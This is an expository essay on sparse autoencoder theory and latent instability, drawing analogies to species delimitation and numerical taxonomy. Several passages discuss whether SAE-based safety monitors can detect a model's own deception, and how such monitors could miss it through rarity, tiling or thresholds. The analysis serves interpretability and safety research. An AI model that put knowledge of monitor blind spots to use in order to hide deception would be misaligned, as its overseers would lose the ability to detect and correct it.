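$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

The directions a₁ to a_M are the same for all texts, while the strengths z₁ to z_M vary. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any one text. The directions must also differ enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out.

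Their uniqueness theorem adds a condition called richness. For every set of K features, there must be texts that contain just those features, at strengths that vary freely. If K is 2, for example, every pair must occur, and the two strengths, plotted against each other, must not all fall on a few straight lines. Under these conditions, an exact dictionary with M latents, at most K of them active at once, must be the original one, apart from the order of its entries. No exact dictionary can have a limit lower than K, and one with fewer than M latents must have at least 2K active at once for some text. Peng and colleagues call 2K "twice the description length", measuring length by the largest number of latents active at once, not in bits.

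They explain the need for extra active latents with a vocabulary that has a word for "sidewalktree" but none for "tree". To describe a tree standing alone, a speaker would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words instead of one. The proof links each feature to the latents needed to rebuild it. If the limit on active latents stays below 2K, a matching argument shows that every feature can be assigned its own latent, so the dictionary must have at least M latents. A further theorem shows that, for almost any choice of directions, a smaller dictionary needs far more active latents. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with a tenth fewer latents than features would need more than 300 active latents for some text.

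The nine compounds for coloured shapes describe each object with one latent instead of two, but they don't contradict the theorem, because that example lacks richness. No object is both red and blue, and every feature has the same strength whenever it is present. If the strengths of red and triangle varied independently, a single "red triangle" latent could rebuild only one ratio between them.

### Common features first

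Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the network has features, and they rebuild activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle, that an SAE which is too small still finds the commonest features. If the features are numbered from most to least common, and pᵢ is the share of activations that contain feature i, then a dictionary of m latents recovers feature i whenever

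$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant independent of m and M. The theorem assumes that the SAE's limit on active latents equals the true K and that its loss is close to the lowest possible. It also assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that feature strengths are spread over a continuous range.

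The theorem gives only a weak guarantee about how many features a dictionary recovers. If feature frequencies fall with the square of their rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features. The constant in the proof also grows so fast with K that it is far too large to guarantee anything useful at 128, the limit Peng and colleagues used in their largest SAEs. But their simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, and in trained SAEs many latents persisted as the dictionary grew.

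Nested features break the assumption that each can occur without the other, so another theorem covers families of a parent and two children. It assumes that exactly one child is present whenever the parent is, and that neither child is too rare. A large enough SAE then has a latent that fires when the parent is present and one for each child. The theorem determines when the latents fire but not their exact directions, because part of one direction can move into another without changing when either latent fires.

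This result appears to conflict with the finding that absorption is the best solution at any dictionary size because the two assume different things about feature strength. Full absorption requires the parent latent's value to equal the parent's strength minus the child's. In the two-feature example, both strengths are always 1, so the value is zero. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent. The value would then have to be negative, which is impossible for a latent, so absorption causes reconstruction errors. They also set a fixed limit on active latents, which doesn't reward using fewer, whereas an L1 penalty always does.

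Their account also explains why a general latent might disappear and return as an SAE grows. An SAE with room for only one pet latent learns one that fires on all pets. With room for two, it may learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", leaving no latent for pets in general. With room for three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. The SAE with two pet latents would look like evidence that the network had no general concept of a pet.

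### Whether deception and refusal meet the conditions

Nobody has shown that deception or refusal meets these conditions in a chat model, and some of the conditions look doubtful. The opening assumption rules out concepts that vary continuously with no separate parts. Shi and colleagues point out that applying such a theorem to a real network requires evidence that its assumptions hold, or a proof that small violations don't undermine the result. A latent with a recognisable label provides neither. They also cite Cui and colleagues, who found that in the cases they analysed, the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under very strict sparsity.

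Richness requires every combination of K features, and some combinations may be impossible. A model that flatly refuses a request is not also fulfilling it, so features for refusing and for complying might never occur together. The recovery principle requires only some texts with each feature and without the other. But refusals often come with an apology and usually follow a harmful request. If the three always appeared together in the training data, no SAE could separate them. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding refusals without apologies and harmful requests that the model fulfils. Separating deception from falsehood in this way is harder, because it requires examples of misleading truths and honest mistakes, and someone has to label them correctly.

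Rarity may be a bigger obstacle, because ordinary training text should contain few examples of a model deceiving its user, though it has many stories and news reports about people deceiving each other. The recovery principle would then predict that latents for deception as a topic appear long before any for the model's own deception. Adding transcripts of deceptive models would make the feature more common, but the dictionary would partly reflect which transcripts the researchers chose.

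Whether absorption would affect these concepts depends on how their strengths vary, which is hard to measure before anyone has found the features. Refusal may have a nearly constant strength, as in the two-feature example, because the model either refuses or does not. In that case, a latent for refusing weapons requests could activate in place of a general refusal latent on some requests at any dictionary size.

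Even if all the conditions held, the theorems would not show that deception is one of the network's features, because the set of features could be unique without any of them matching what people call deception. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when latents can match a human concept. It treats the concept as a set of examples, and its results do not depend on sparsity. In a standard SAE, a latent fires on every activation to one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can match deception only if such a boundary separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. Requiring several latents to fire together allows more complicated shapes, but the resulting region always includes every point between any two of its members. If some honest statements lie between bluffs and forgeries in the space of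 activations, no such combination can match deception exactly, and a monitor would have to raise the alarm when any one of several detectors fires. Researchers could use labelled examples to check which of these cases holds, but they would need many more examples than the activation has dimensions, because a flat boundary can separate almost any small sample.

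## Statistical models that divide continuous variation

Some variation is gradual, both among animals and inside neural networks. A method designed to return separate units will still divide this variation into units, and often into more of them as the data or the dictionary grows. Geneticists have studied this problem in software that counts species from DNA, and part of their explanation also applies to sparse autoencoders.

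### Counting species from DNA

The software uses a statistical model called the multispecies coalescent. The model starts from copies of one short stretch of the genome, a locus, taken from several animals. Any two copies descend from a single copy in some ancestor, and geneticists say that the two coalesce in that ancestor. In a population of N animals that mate at random, two copies coalesce 2N generations back on average, but the time varies widely from locus to locus by chance.

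Suppose the population split in two T generations ago and the halves have not interbred since. Two copies from the same half may coalesce at any time, but copies from different halves cannot coalesce more recently than T generations ago. The split therefore leaves a statistical trace across many loci, even if no single locus shows it reliably.

A program called BPP looks for this trace by comparing models that group the populations supplied by the biologist into species in different ways. For two populations, the one-species model fits one number, the population size. The two-species model fits four: the date of the split and the sizes of the two populations and their common ancestor. BPP calculates how well each model predicts the DNA, averaging over the family trees that each locus could have, and converts the results into a probability for each model.

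In this model, a species is any population that has stopped exchanging genes with others. *Embracing heterogeneity* points out that this separation may have lasted only a short time, and that the "species" may be only populations by other criteria. Sukumaran and Knowles (2017), in *Multispecies Coalescent Species Delimitation*, say that "multipopulation coalescent" would be a more accurate name for the model.

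Sukumaran and Knowles also measured the consequences in simulations where speciation takes time. Populations split at one rate and matured into full species at another. Some simulations ran for a fixed time and others until there were five species. The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017) reports that BPP counted the separate lineages correctly but reported up to 5 to 13 times too many species and never too few.

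The size of that error depends on the simulation, because a program that counts populations will overcount more when fewer of them become species. *The Spectre of Too Many Species* (Leaché, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) makes the more basic objection that becoming a species left no mark on the DNA in the simulation, so no method could have recovered the true number of species from the sequences. A population could also become a species within ten generations of splitting off, which no taxonomist would accept.

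But BPP also overcounts species among real animals. Its developers helped write this reply and confirmed the problem. *Hierarchical Heuristic Species Delimitation Under the Multispecies Coalescent Model with Migration* (Kornai, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 99 pairs of fruit fly populations, in which BPP classed 80 pairs as separate species although only 69 were reproductively isolated. In another study, of 48 populations of a land snail, classifications based on body form suggested three to nine species, while BPP suggested 45 to 48.

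### Why more data adds species

In *Genomic tools for species discovery inflate estimates of species numbers, biologists contend* (2017), Knowles called it ironic that "the more genomic data we collect, the less certain we are" about where the boundaries lie. BPP, however, assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer as researchers add data.

Leaché and colleagues show why by simulating two populations that each received ten migrants from the other per generation, enough to make them one species under any definition. Neither of BPP's models is true here, since one has no split and the other has no migration. Two copies from different populations coalesced after the split at 62.75% of loci, compared with 63.21% for two copies from the same population. The two-species model can fit this slight difference with a very recent split. With 100,000 loci or more, its best estimate of the split's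 age settled at about a thirtieth of the true value rather than zero.

Let D₁ be the average error per locus of the best one-species model and D₂ that of the best two-species model. The error here is the information lost by using the model in place of the truth. With L loci, and no initial preference for either model, the odds are approximately

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{two species})}{P(\text{one species})} \approx L\,(D_1 - D_2)$$

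If D₁ is even slightly larger than D₂, enough loci will make the odds for two species overwhelming. Adding migration to the two-species model does not prevent this, because that model is then exactly right and D₂ is zero. If the two populations mate at random, the errors are equal and the simpler model is favored.

Leaché and colleagues compare this to testing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A hundred tosses will rarely reveal the bias and a million almost certainly will, but nobody can determine whether a bias of one percentage point matters by tossing the coin more times. They still recommend comparing models for animals that look alike and live in the same place, because if such animals remain genetically distinct, something must be preventing them from interbreeding.

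### Gradual change across a landscape

Many animals breed close to where they were born, so two animals from opposite ends of a species' range are less closely related than two neighbours. Geneticists call this isolation by distance. It can produce large differences between the ends of the range without any boundary between them.

*Phylogenetics in space* (Hancock, Lehmberg and Blackmon, 2022) simulated four species, each spread continuously over a landscape. It sampled two of the species at three sites each, the centre and two edges of the range, and the other two at random from across the range, so the BPP analysis started with eight groups. When the animals moved little, BPP estimated eight species, the same as the number of groups. When they moved more widely, it estimated five, close to the true four.

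Two other programs, which look for a change in how the family tree branches, did better as long as the samples included the centre of the range. Animals from the centre tend to have older common ancestors, which breaks up the apparent clusters at the edges. Without these animals, the two programs also found false clusters. Physical traits are also an unreliable check. Hancock and colleagues simulated 20 traits that evolved at random along the tree and found a good chance that at least one would separate the sampling sites.

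Mason, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Coalescent-based species delimitation is sensitive to geographic sampling and isolation by distance*, found the same effect in real animals. They sampled mayflies along a slope in the Ecuadorian Andes, then repeated the analysis without the middle sites. The result wrongly supported dividing the mayflies into several species. In their simulations, the error was largest when isolation by distance was strong, but it persisted even when neighbouring populations exchanged many genes.

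### Attempts to correct the count

One response is to stop asking whether a split exists and measure how deep it is. Jackson and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2017, the genealogical divergence index (gdi). It uses two gene copies from population A and one from population B. P₁ is the probability that the two copies from A coalesce with each other before either coalesces with the copy from B. If the populations are fully mixed, each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to coalesce first, so P₁ is one third. If they have been separate for a very long time, P₁ is close to 1. The index rescales this range to run from 0 to 1:

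$$gdi = \frac{3P_1 - 1}{2}$$

When there is no gene flow, the formula becomes simpler. The two copies from A fail to coalesce before the split with probability e^(−T/2N), where N is the size of population A. All three copies then enter the ancestral population, where the A copies have a one-in-three chance of coalescing first. P₁ is therefore 1 − ⅔e^(−T/2N), which gives

$$gdi = 1 - e^{-T/2N}$$

Jackson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a value below 0.2 means one species, a value above 0.7 means two, and anything between is ambiguous. For a population of 10,000 animals, the value is ambiguous from about 4,500 to about 24,000 generations after the split.

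The index corrects some obvious errors. BPP's model comparison had treated four human populations as four species, but Leaché and colleagues applied the index to the same data and found no support for more than one. However, the index depends on population size as well as time, so a population of 100 animals would pass 0.7 after only about 240 generations. If population A is much smaller than population B, the index can also count A as a separate species from B but not B as separate from A. Leaché and colleagues suggest that the wide ambiguous range may exist because species definitions are arbitrary, in which case a better index would not remove it.

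Kornai and colleagues turned the index into two procedures for larger groups of populations. The merging procedure starts with every population separate and works from the tips of the family tree towards the root, joining two groups if the index is below 0.2 in either direction. The splitting procedure starts with one species and divides it only if the index is above 0.5 in both directions and above 0.7 in at least one. They tried both on simulated DNA from four neighbouring populations of one species and a fifth that had become fully isolated. BPP's model comparison gave five species, with 100% support for every split. Merging gave the correct number, two, while splitting gave one. Kornai and colleagues attribute such disagreements between merging and splitting mainly to their different cut-offs. The two procedures are therefore most useful together, because comparing their results shows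 how much the answer depends on the cut-off.

Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021), in *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, reject the cut-offs because they come from a few datasets and have no basis in theory. Their program, DELINEATE, models the formation of populations and their development into species as separate processes. It first takes a tree of populations from a program such as BPP. The chance that a population completes speciation along a branch lasting t generations is then

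$$1 - e^{-\sigma t}$$

The rate σ is unknown, so the biologist labels some populations whose species are already settled, and the program estimates σ from these. In simulations with 80 populations, five of them unlabelled, the program assigned all five correctly 96% of the time when speciation was slow. Without any labels, the biologist has to supply σ. The program's top-ranked grouping was then correct in only 12 of 1,000 runs. Its 95% confidence set usually included the true grouping, but half of these sets contained more than 16,000 groupings.

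Sukumaran and colleagues regard the labels as a strength because biologists can apply whichever species concept suits the organisms. Relying on labels also means that the program learns its granularity from whoever labels the data, as a probe does.

### Covering a circle with latents

An SAE can divide a continuous feature in much the same way. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. A circle is a simple example of a feature manifold, a feature whose values form a continuous curve or surface. The circle has no natural divisions, yet SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided it into shorter and shorter arcs, with each latent firing on its own arc. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

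The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest. The L1 penalty is 1 when a point lies exactly on a latent's direction and higher when it lies between two. Averaged over the circle, it is

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average L1 penalty |
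|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

The penalty cannot fall below 1, but each additional latent brings it slightly closer to that limit. A trained encoder can only approximate these values because it calculates each latent's value with a simple formula.

BPP finds more species as data is added because evidence for even a slight difference accumulates, whereas an SAE finds more arcs when a researcher gives it more latents, and would do so even with unlimited data. Both procedures favor finer divisions whether or not the differences matter.

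Tiling also uses up latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues model training as allocating a fixed number of latents, each to the feature where it reduces the loss most. They number features from most to least common, and feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), so frequencies fall off faster when α is larger. The loss from a feature represented by n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is small, additional tiles keep reducing the loss even after a feature already has many.

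If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, the number of features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, for example, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents would find only about 29 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the others were either present or absent. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were all allocated to the manifold.

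This could affect a safety monitor even if deception has no continuous structure. Ever finer divisions of something common, such as position in a sentence, might take up a latent that would otherwise represent the model's own deception, which is probably rare. The danger is probably greater with surfaces that have more dimensions than the circle, because they need many more tiles to cover them equally finely. For the circle, in the calculation above, the benefit of further tiles shrinks with the square of their number, so it soon becomes negligible.

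Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They also assume that features are perpendicular and that each latent serves only one feature, which rules out absorption. Encouragingly, they found that the SAEs stopped tiling and their loss levelled off early when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. This may be because a latent needs a threshold to fire on a narrow arc, and a fixed threshold gives a different arc at each distance.

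### Curved concepts in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for continuous features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as age, temperature or colour. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. Some smoothness was to be expected, because the researchers chose sentences that covered the whole range of values. They also moved activations gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly too. This is better evidence that the model uses the continuous structure.

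Bhalla and colleagues then asked how SAEs represent such shapes. An SAE could do what they call capture, using a small group of latents that all fire for every value and whose relative strengths indicate the position. It could also tile the shape, with different latents for different values. They found that SAEs mix the two, dividing some parts of a shape more finely than necessary while several latents redundantly cover others. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, capture worked best when about four latents were active at once.

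If this is common, stability across dictionaries becomes a less useful test of whether a feature is real. Two SAEs trained from different starting points can tile the same circle differently, so their latents would not match even though both describe the feature correctly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability researchers have found in SAEs. It would also explain why steering with a single latent often works poorly, since moving in a straight line soon leads off a curved shape.

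The larger shape may still be recoverable from a dictionary that has split it up. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by measuring which ones tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other. On artificial data, the groups matched the original shapes. The researchers consider the method unreliable in real models because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but they know of no better one.

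### Choosing a grain by description length

Another remedy is to arrange the SAE's directions in groups and apply the sparsity penalty to each group as a whole, as in a block-sparse dictionary. The penalty can be the length of the group's combined contribution rather than the sum of its separate values. A group of two directions can then represent every point on the circle at a penalty of 1, the lowest possible, so dividing the circle further would not reduce the penalty. The researcher still has to choose the size of the groups. This penalty is also lower when unrelated features that often occur together share a group. For example, two perpendicular features of strength 1 incur a total penalty of 2 in separate groups but only √2 in the same one.

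A way to compare such dictionaries is to count the bits needed to describe the data, including the dictionary itself. The principle of minimum description length recommends the dictionary with the lowest total:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the dictionary} + \text{bits for all the activations}$$

Suppose we want to record each text's position on a circle to a precision of one part in 256, which takes 8 bits per text. With eight tiles, we need 3 bits to name the tile and 5 to give the position within it. With 64 tiles, we need 6 bits for the tile and 2 for the position. The total is always 8 bits, so adding tiles only makes the dictionary larger. The shortest description uses one group of two directions.

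The answer changes if the activations lie in eight tight clusters with nothing between them. The code then needs 3 bits to name the cluster and none for position, which saves 5 bits per text. If each direction consists of 3,000 numbers of 16 bits each, using eight latents instead of two adds 288,000 bits to the dictionary. The saving offsets this after 57,600 texts. Description length, unlike the L1 penalty, can therefore distinguish real gaps from an even continuum.

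Description length does less well with intermediate cases. Suppose that the positions on the circle are slightly uneven, and that giving shorter names to the more crowded arcs saves a hundredth of a bit per text. After 28.8 million texts, the savings would equal the bits needed to describe the six additional latents. As with BPP, enough data will justify a division for almost any real difference, however slight. The result also depends on the precision required. Specifying only which eighth of the circle a point is in would take 3 bits with either dictionary. Description length makes the choice of grain explicit and gives a way to calculate its consequences, but someone still has to decide how much precision is worth the extra bits.

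### If deceptiveness comes in degrees

People can mislead each other to different degrees. A seller might describe a car's faults accurately, play them down, leave one out or deny that there are any. A network might represent these degrees as a range without clear boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues' results for quantities such as age and temperature do not show whether it does, because those quantities are already continuous in the world.

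If deceptiveness were the strength of one feature along a single direction, one latent could represent the whole range, with higher values for more serious cases, and there would be no reason for an SAE to split it among several. But if mild and serious deception lay in different directions along a curve, an SAE could give each stretch of the curve its own latent. A larger dictionary might then contain latents for "slight exaggeration", "evasive answer" and "flat denial", and a researcher could mistake them for separate kinds of deception, even though their number would depend on the dictionary size. A monitor based on one of these latents would miss deception milder or more serious than the stretch that latent covered.

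Training data could hide such a range, just as missing sites in the middle distort species counts. Natarajan and colleagues trained their general probe only on honest and deceptive examples, with no intermediate cases. Such data would probably form two well-separated groups whether or not the network represents a continuum, because of how the researchers collected the examples.

A better test would use statements on the same subject that become more misleading in small steps, with people who do not see the activations rating how misleading each one is. If the activations still fell into separate groups with few between them, that would be evidence of a real division. If the activations changed gradually, researchers could repeat the weekday experiment by shifting an activation along the path in small steps and checking whether the model's answers became steadily more misleading. If the model's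 behaviour changed suddenly at some point on a smooth path, anyone building a monitor would have a reason to put the threshold there.

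## Grouping by similarity, in organisms and in dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same network may differ in size, random starting point or training data. To decide whether both contain the same latent, researchers usually measure how similar two latents are and accept the match if the similarity exceeds a cut-off. In the 1950s and 1960s, some taxonomists tried to classify all organisms in much the same way. Their critics found that the results depended on several choices the taxonomist made, and researchers face most of those choices again when they compare latents.

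### Numerical taxonomy

Robert Sokal, an entomologist, and Peter Sneath, a microbiologist, set out the method in their 1963 book *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*. They thought taxonomists relied too heavily on personal judgement about which traits mattered, and they wanted a procedure that anyone could repeat with the same result. The taxonomist lists as many traits as possible and codes each one as a number, giving them all equal weight. A formula is used to calculate the similarity or distance between each pair of organisms. A clustering algorithm then joins the most similar organisms into groups and the groups into larger ones, which produces a tree. The taxonomist cuts the tree at a chosen level, and each branch below the cut becomes a group.

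The table shows a schematic example with eight yes-or-no traits. The last six might be feathers, wings and other adaptations for flight. The distance between two animals is the number of traits on which they differ.

| Animal | Traits | Distance to lizard | Distance to crocodile | Distance to bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 00000000 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Crocodile | 11000000 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Bird | 11111111 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

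A common clustering rule, average linkage, joins the closest pair first, so the lizard and the crocodile form a group at a distance of 2. The bird's distance to this group is the average of 8 and 6, so it joins at 7. A cut at 1 gives three groups, a cut at 4 gives two and a cut at 8 gives one. The taxonomist cannot determine from the traits which of these levels is the species or the genus. Sokal and Sneath accepted this and proposed naming groups by their level instead, so that an "80-phenon" would be a group formed at 80% similarity.

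Critics objected more strongly to the idea of a neutral list of traits. The six flight traits depend on one another, so a taxonomist could reasonably code them as one. The lizard then becomes 000, the crocodile 110 and the bird 111. The crocodile is now 1 away from the bird and 2 away from the lizard, so it joins the bird first, although the information about the animals has not changed.

The choice of similarity measure can have the same effect. In the original table, the lizard and the crocodile are close mainly because both lack six things that birds have. Some measures, such as the Jaccard coefficient, ignore shared absences. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of traits that both animals have by the number that at least one has. It gives 2/8 for the crocodile and the bird, and zero for the lizard with either of them, so the crocodile again joins the bird. Crocodiles are more closely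 related to birds than to lizards, but a pheneticist can't use this to choose between the measures, because the method deliberately leaves out descent.

Even with the traits and distances fixed, the number of groups can depend on the clustering rule. Single linkage measures the distance to a group from its nearest member, so the bird would join at 6 instead of 7. A cut at 6.5 would give one group under single linkage and two under average linkage.

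Pheneticists replied that such quirks matter less as the number of traits grows, because a cluster of related traits can dominate a list of eight but not a list of several hundred drawn from the whole body. They also argued that weighting traits by importance requires knowing in advance which traits are important, which is part of what the classification is supposed to reveal. Taxonomists could test the first argument on insects by classifying the same species once by their larvae and once by their adults. The two classifications often agreed only partly, so a long list of traits from one stage of life did not represent the whole animal.

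Listing every possible trait would not help either. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if all possible traits count equally, any two different things are equally similar. A yes-or-no trait can be treated as a list of the animals that have it. Three animals allow eight such lists, including the empty one, and any two of the animals are either both on or both off exactly four of them. A taxonomist therefore has to count some traits and leave others out to find the lizard closer to the crocodile than to the bird.

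The pheneticists' best reply is that their choices are at least visible. Two taxonomists who disagree can compare their traits, formula and cut, and see which one caused the disagreement.

### The gap between bacterial species

Cutting the three-animal tree anywhere between 2 and 7 gives the same two groups. If there were such a wide gap among organisms in general, a taxonomist would hardly need to choose a level, because almost any level would do. But the gap exists here only because the table has three animals. Adding extinct feathered dinosaurs would fill much of the space between the crocodile and the bird.

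*High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries* (Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger test, which compared about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Each of the 8 billion comparisons estimated the average nucleotide identity (ANI), the percentage of matching DNA letters in the genes that two genomes share. About 680 million comparisons gave a value above 76%, but only 17 million of these, or 2.5%, fell between 83% and 95%. The values formed one peak below this range, for distant relatives, and another above it, for close ones.

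A cut at 95% also matched the existing names. Among pairs above it, 93.1% belonged to the same named species, and most of the exceptions paired *Escherichia coli* with *Shigella*, which are known to be genetically close despite their different names. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because microbiologists had long used an older laboratory test to define species, and *Sequence-discrete species for prokaryotes and other microbes* reports that the test's standard threshold corresponds to an ANI of about 95%. The names therefore already reflected a similar cut, though the gap itself does not depend on them.

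The gap in similarity between bacterial species may depend on which bacteria laboratories choose to sequence. The database contained more than 5,000 genomes of *E. coli*, many of them nearly identical. In *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, Murray, Gao and Wu (2021) simulated 3,000 genomes on a family tree that branched at a constant rate, with no species boundaries. The number of genome pairs fell steadily as similarity increased. But when 30 of the 3,000 genomes were each represented by two near-copies, a second peak appeared at the highest similarities, with a gap below it.

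The simulation also shows that the small number of intermediate pairs proves little. Jain and colleagues had found 0.21% of all pairs between 83% and 95%, while the continuously varying simulated genomes had 0.11% there. Almost any two bacteria picked at random are distant relatives, so intermediate pairs will always be a small share of the total. Murray and colleagues then took two real genomes from each of 397 well-sampled species. The two peaks appeared again when they chose the two genomes at random, but the upper peak flattened when they chose the two most different genomes from each species.

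Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) reply that choosing the most different pair also biases the sample, because it ignores how common each kind of genome is. They instead use DNA fragments taken directly from seawater, soil or the gut, so their sample isn't limited to organisms that can be grown in a laboratory. When researchers match such fragments to a reference genome, they usually find many with more than 95% identity and few between 85% and 95%. Intermediate organisms therefore exist, but they are rare in places where close relatives of the reference organism are common.

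Other environmental studies support this. In *Consistent Metagenome-Derived Metrics Verify and Delineate Bacterial Species Boundaries*, Olm, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2020) found separate groups in several large surveys, and evidence that bacteria within a group exchange genes, which would help keep them similar. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* reports separate species even across continents, although earlier work on marine microbes had suggested that the gaps between groups blur when samples come from distant places.

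The environmental DNA is good evidence against the claim that laboratories produced the gap, at least within a habitat. It does not show that one boundary fits all microbes, and Rodriguez-R and colleagues do not claim that it does. They put the boundary at about 90–92% similarity for some marine groups, while strains of the anthrax bacterium are more than 99% alike.

*An ANI gap within bacterial species* examines 18,123 complete genomes from 330 species and finds another shortage of pairs besides the one near 95%, this time between 99.2% and 99.8%. That range contained about 236,000 pairs, whereas an even spread would have put 642,000 there, and many species had more than one gap. A taxonomist who draws boundaries only at gaps may therefore still have to choose between a coarse grouping and a fine one.

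### Stitching dictionaries together

Researchers usually compare latents by treating the numbers that make up each latent's direction as its traits and measuring resemblance with cosine similarity. Leask and colleagues used this approach to test whether a larger dictionary only subdivides what a smaller one already contains. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now represented twice, so the latent has to replace its counterparts instead of being added alongside them.

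Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary. For SAEs trained on GPT-2, they set the cut-off at 0.7 because adding latents below it tended to reduce the error, while adding latents above it tended to increase it. The effect on error is a better reason for a cut-off than the three-animal tree offers, because it doesn't come from similarity itself. But the cut-off varied between models, and they used 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

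The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these novel latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Squared error was higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. So the smaller dictionary was missing some information altogether, and was not just a coarser summary of the same content.

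To exchange the remaining latents, the researchers linked every pair across the two dictionaries whose similarity exceeded the cut-off, then swapped each connected group as a whole. As in single linkage, two latents can end up in the same group without being similar to each other if a chain of others connects them. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could move in steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, and the average error fell at each step.

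Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several in the smaller one, which suggested that these larger-dictionary latents were compounds. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of a network's activations. They took the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and rebuilt each from about four of 2,304 meta-latents. Besides the parts mentioned earlier, the Einstein latent included a meta-latent for words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

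These parts are meaningful, but that does not make them more basic than the latents they came from. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so Leask and colleagues had in effect described a large dictionary in terms of a small one.

Peng and colleagues did the reverse and described small dictionaries in terms of a large one. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, they found one that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. They could write its direction as a mixture of five directions from a dictionary of 131,072 latents, each with a narrower meaning. They call the mixture a molecule and treat the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms. This makes the large dictionary look more basic, contrary to Leask and colleagues' results.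 Peng and colleagues say that large dictionaries contain compounds because researchers allowed too few latents to be active at once. If so, raising the limit should replace the Einstein latent with latents for its separate parts, which researchers could test in GPT-2.

### Retraining with another random seed

An SAE with a different dictionary size has a different task, so we should expect some differences in its latents. The random seed changes only the initial weights, so if the training data and the loss determined a single set of latents, SAEs trained with different seeds should all learn it.

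Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

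The similarities had two peaks, as they did for the bacterial genomes. Shared latents lay near the top of the scale, and the rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had partners that were mostly unrelated to them. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour, instead of forcing every latent to have its own partner, gave almost the same share of orphans, so the forced pairing does not by itself explain the low peak. A cut-off near 0.7 is therefore a reasonable way to separate latents that have a counterpart from those that do not in these dictionaries, but it does not show that the shared latents are indivisible.

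Some orphans were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its firing well in an automated test. Its partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Latents that fired rarely were more likely to be orphans. A researcher who trains a single dictionary may therefore miss concepts that would appear in one trained with another seed.

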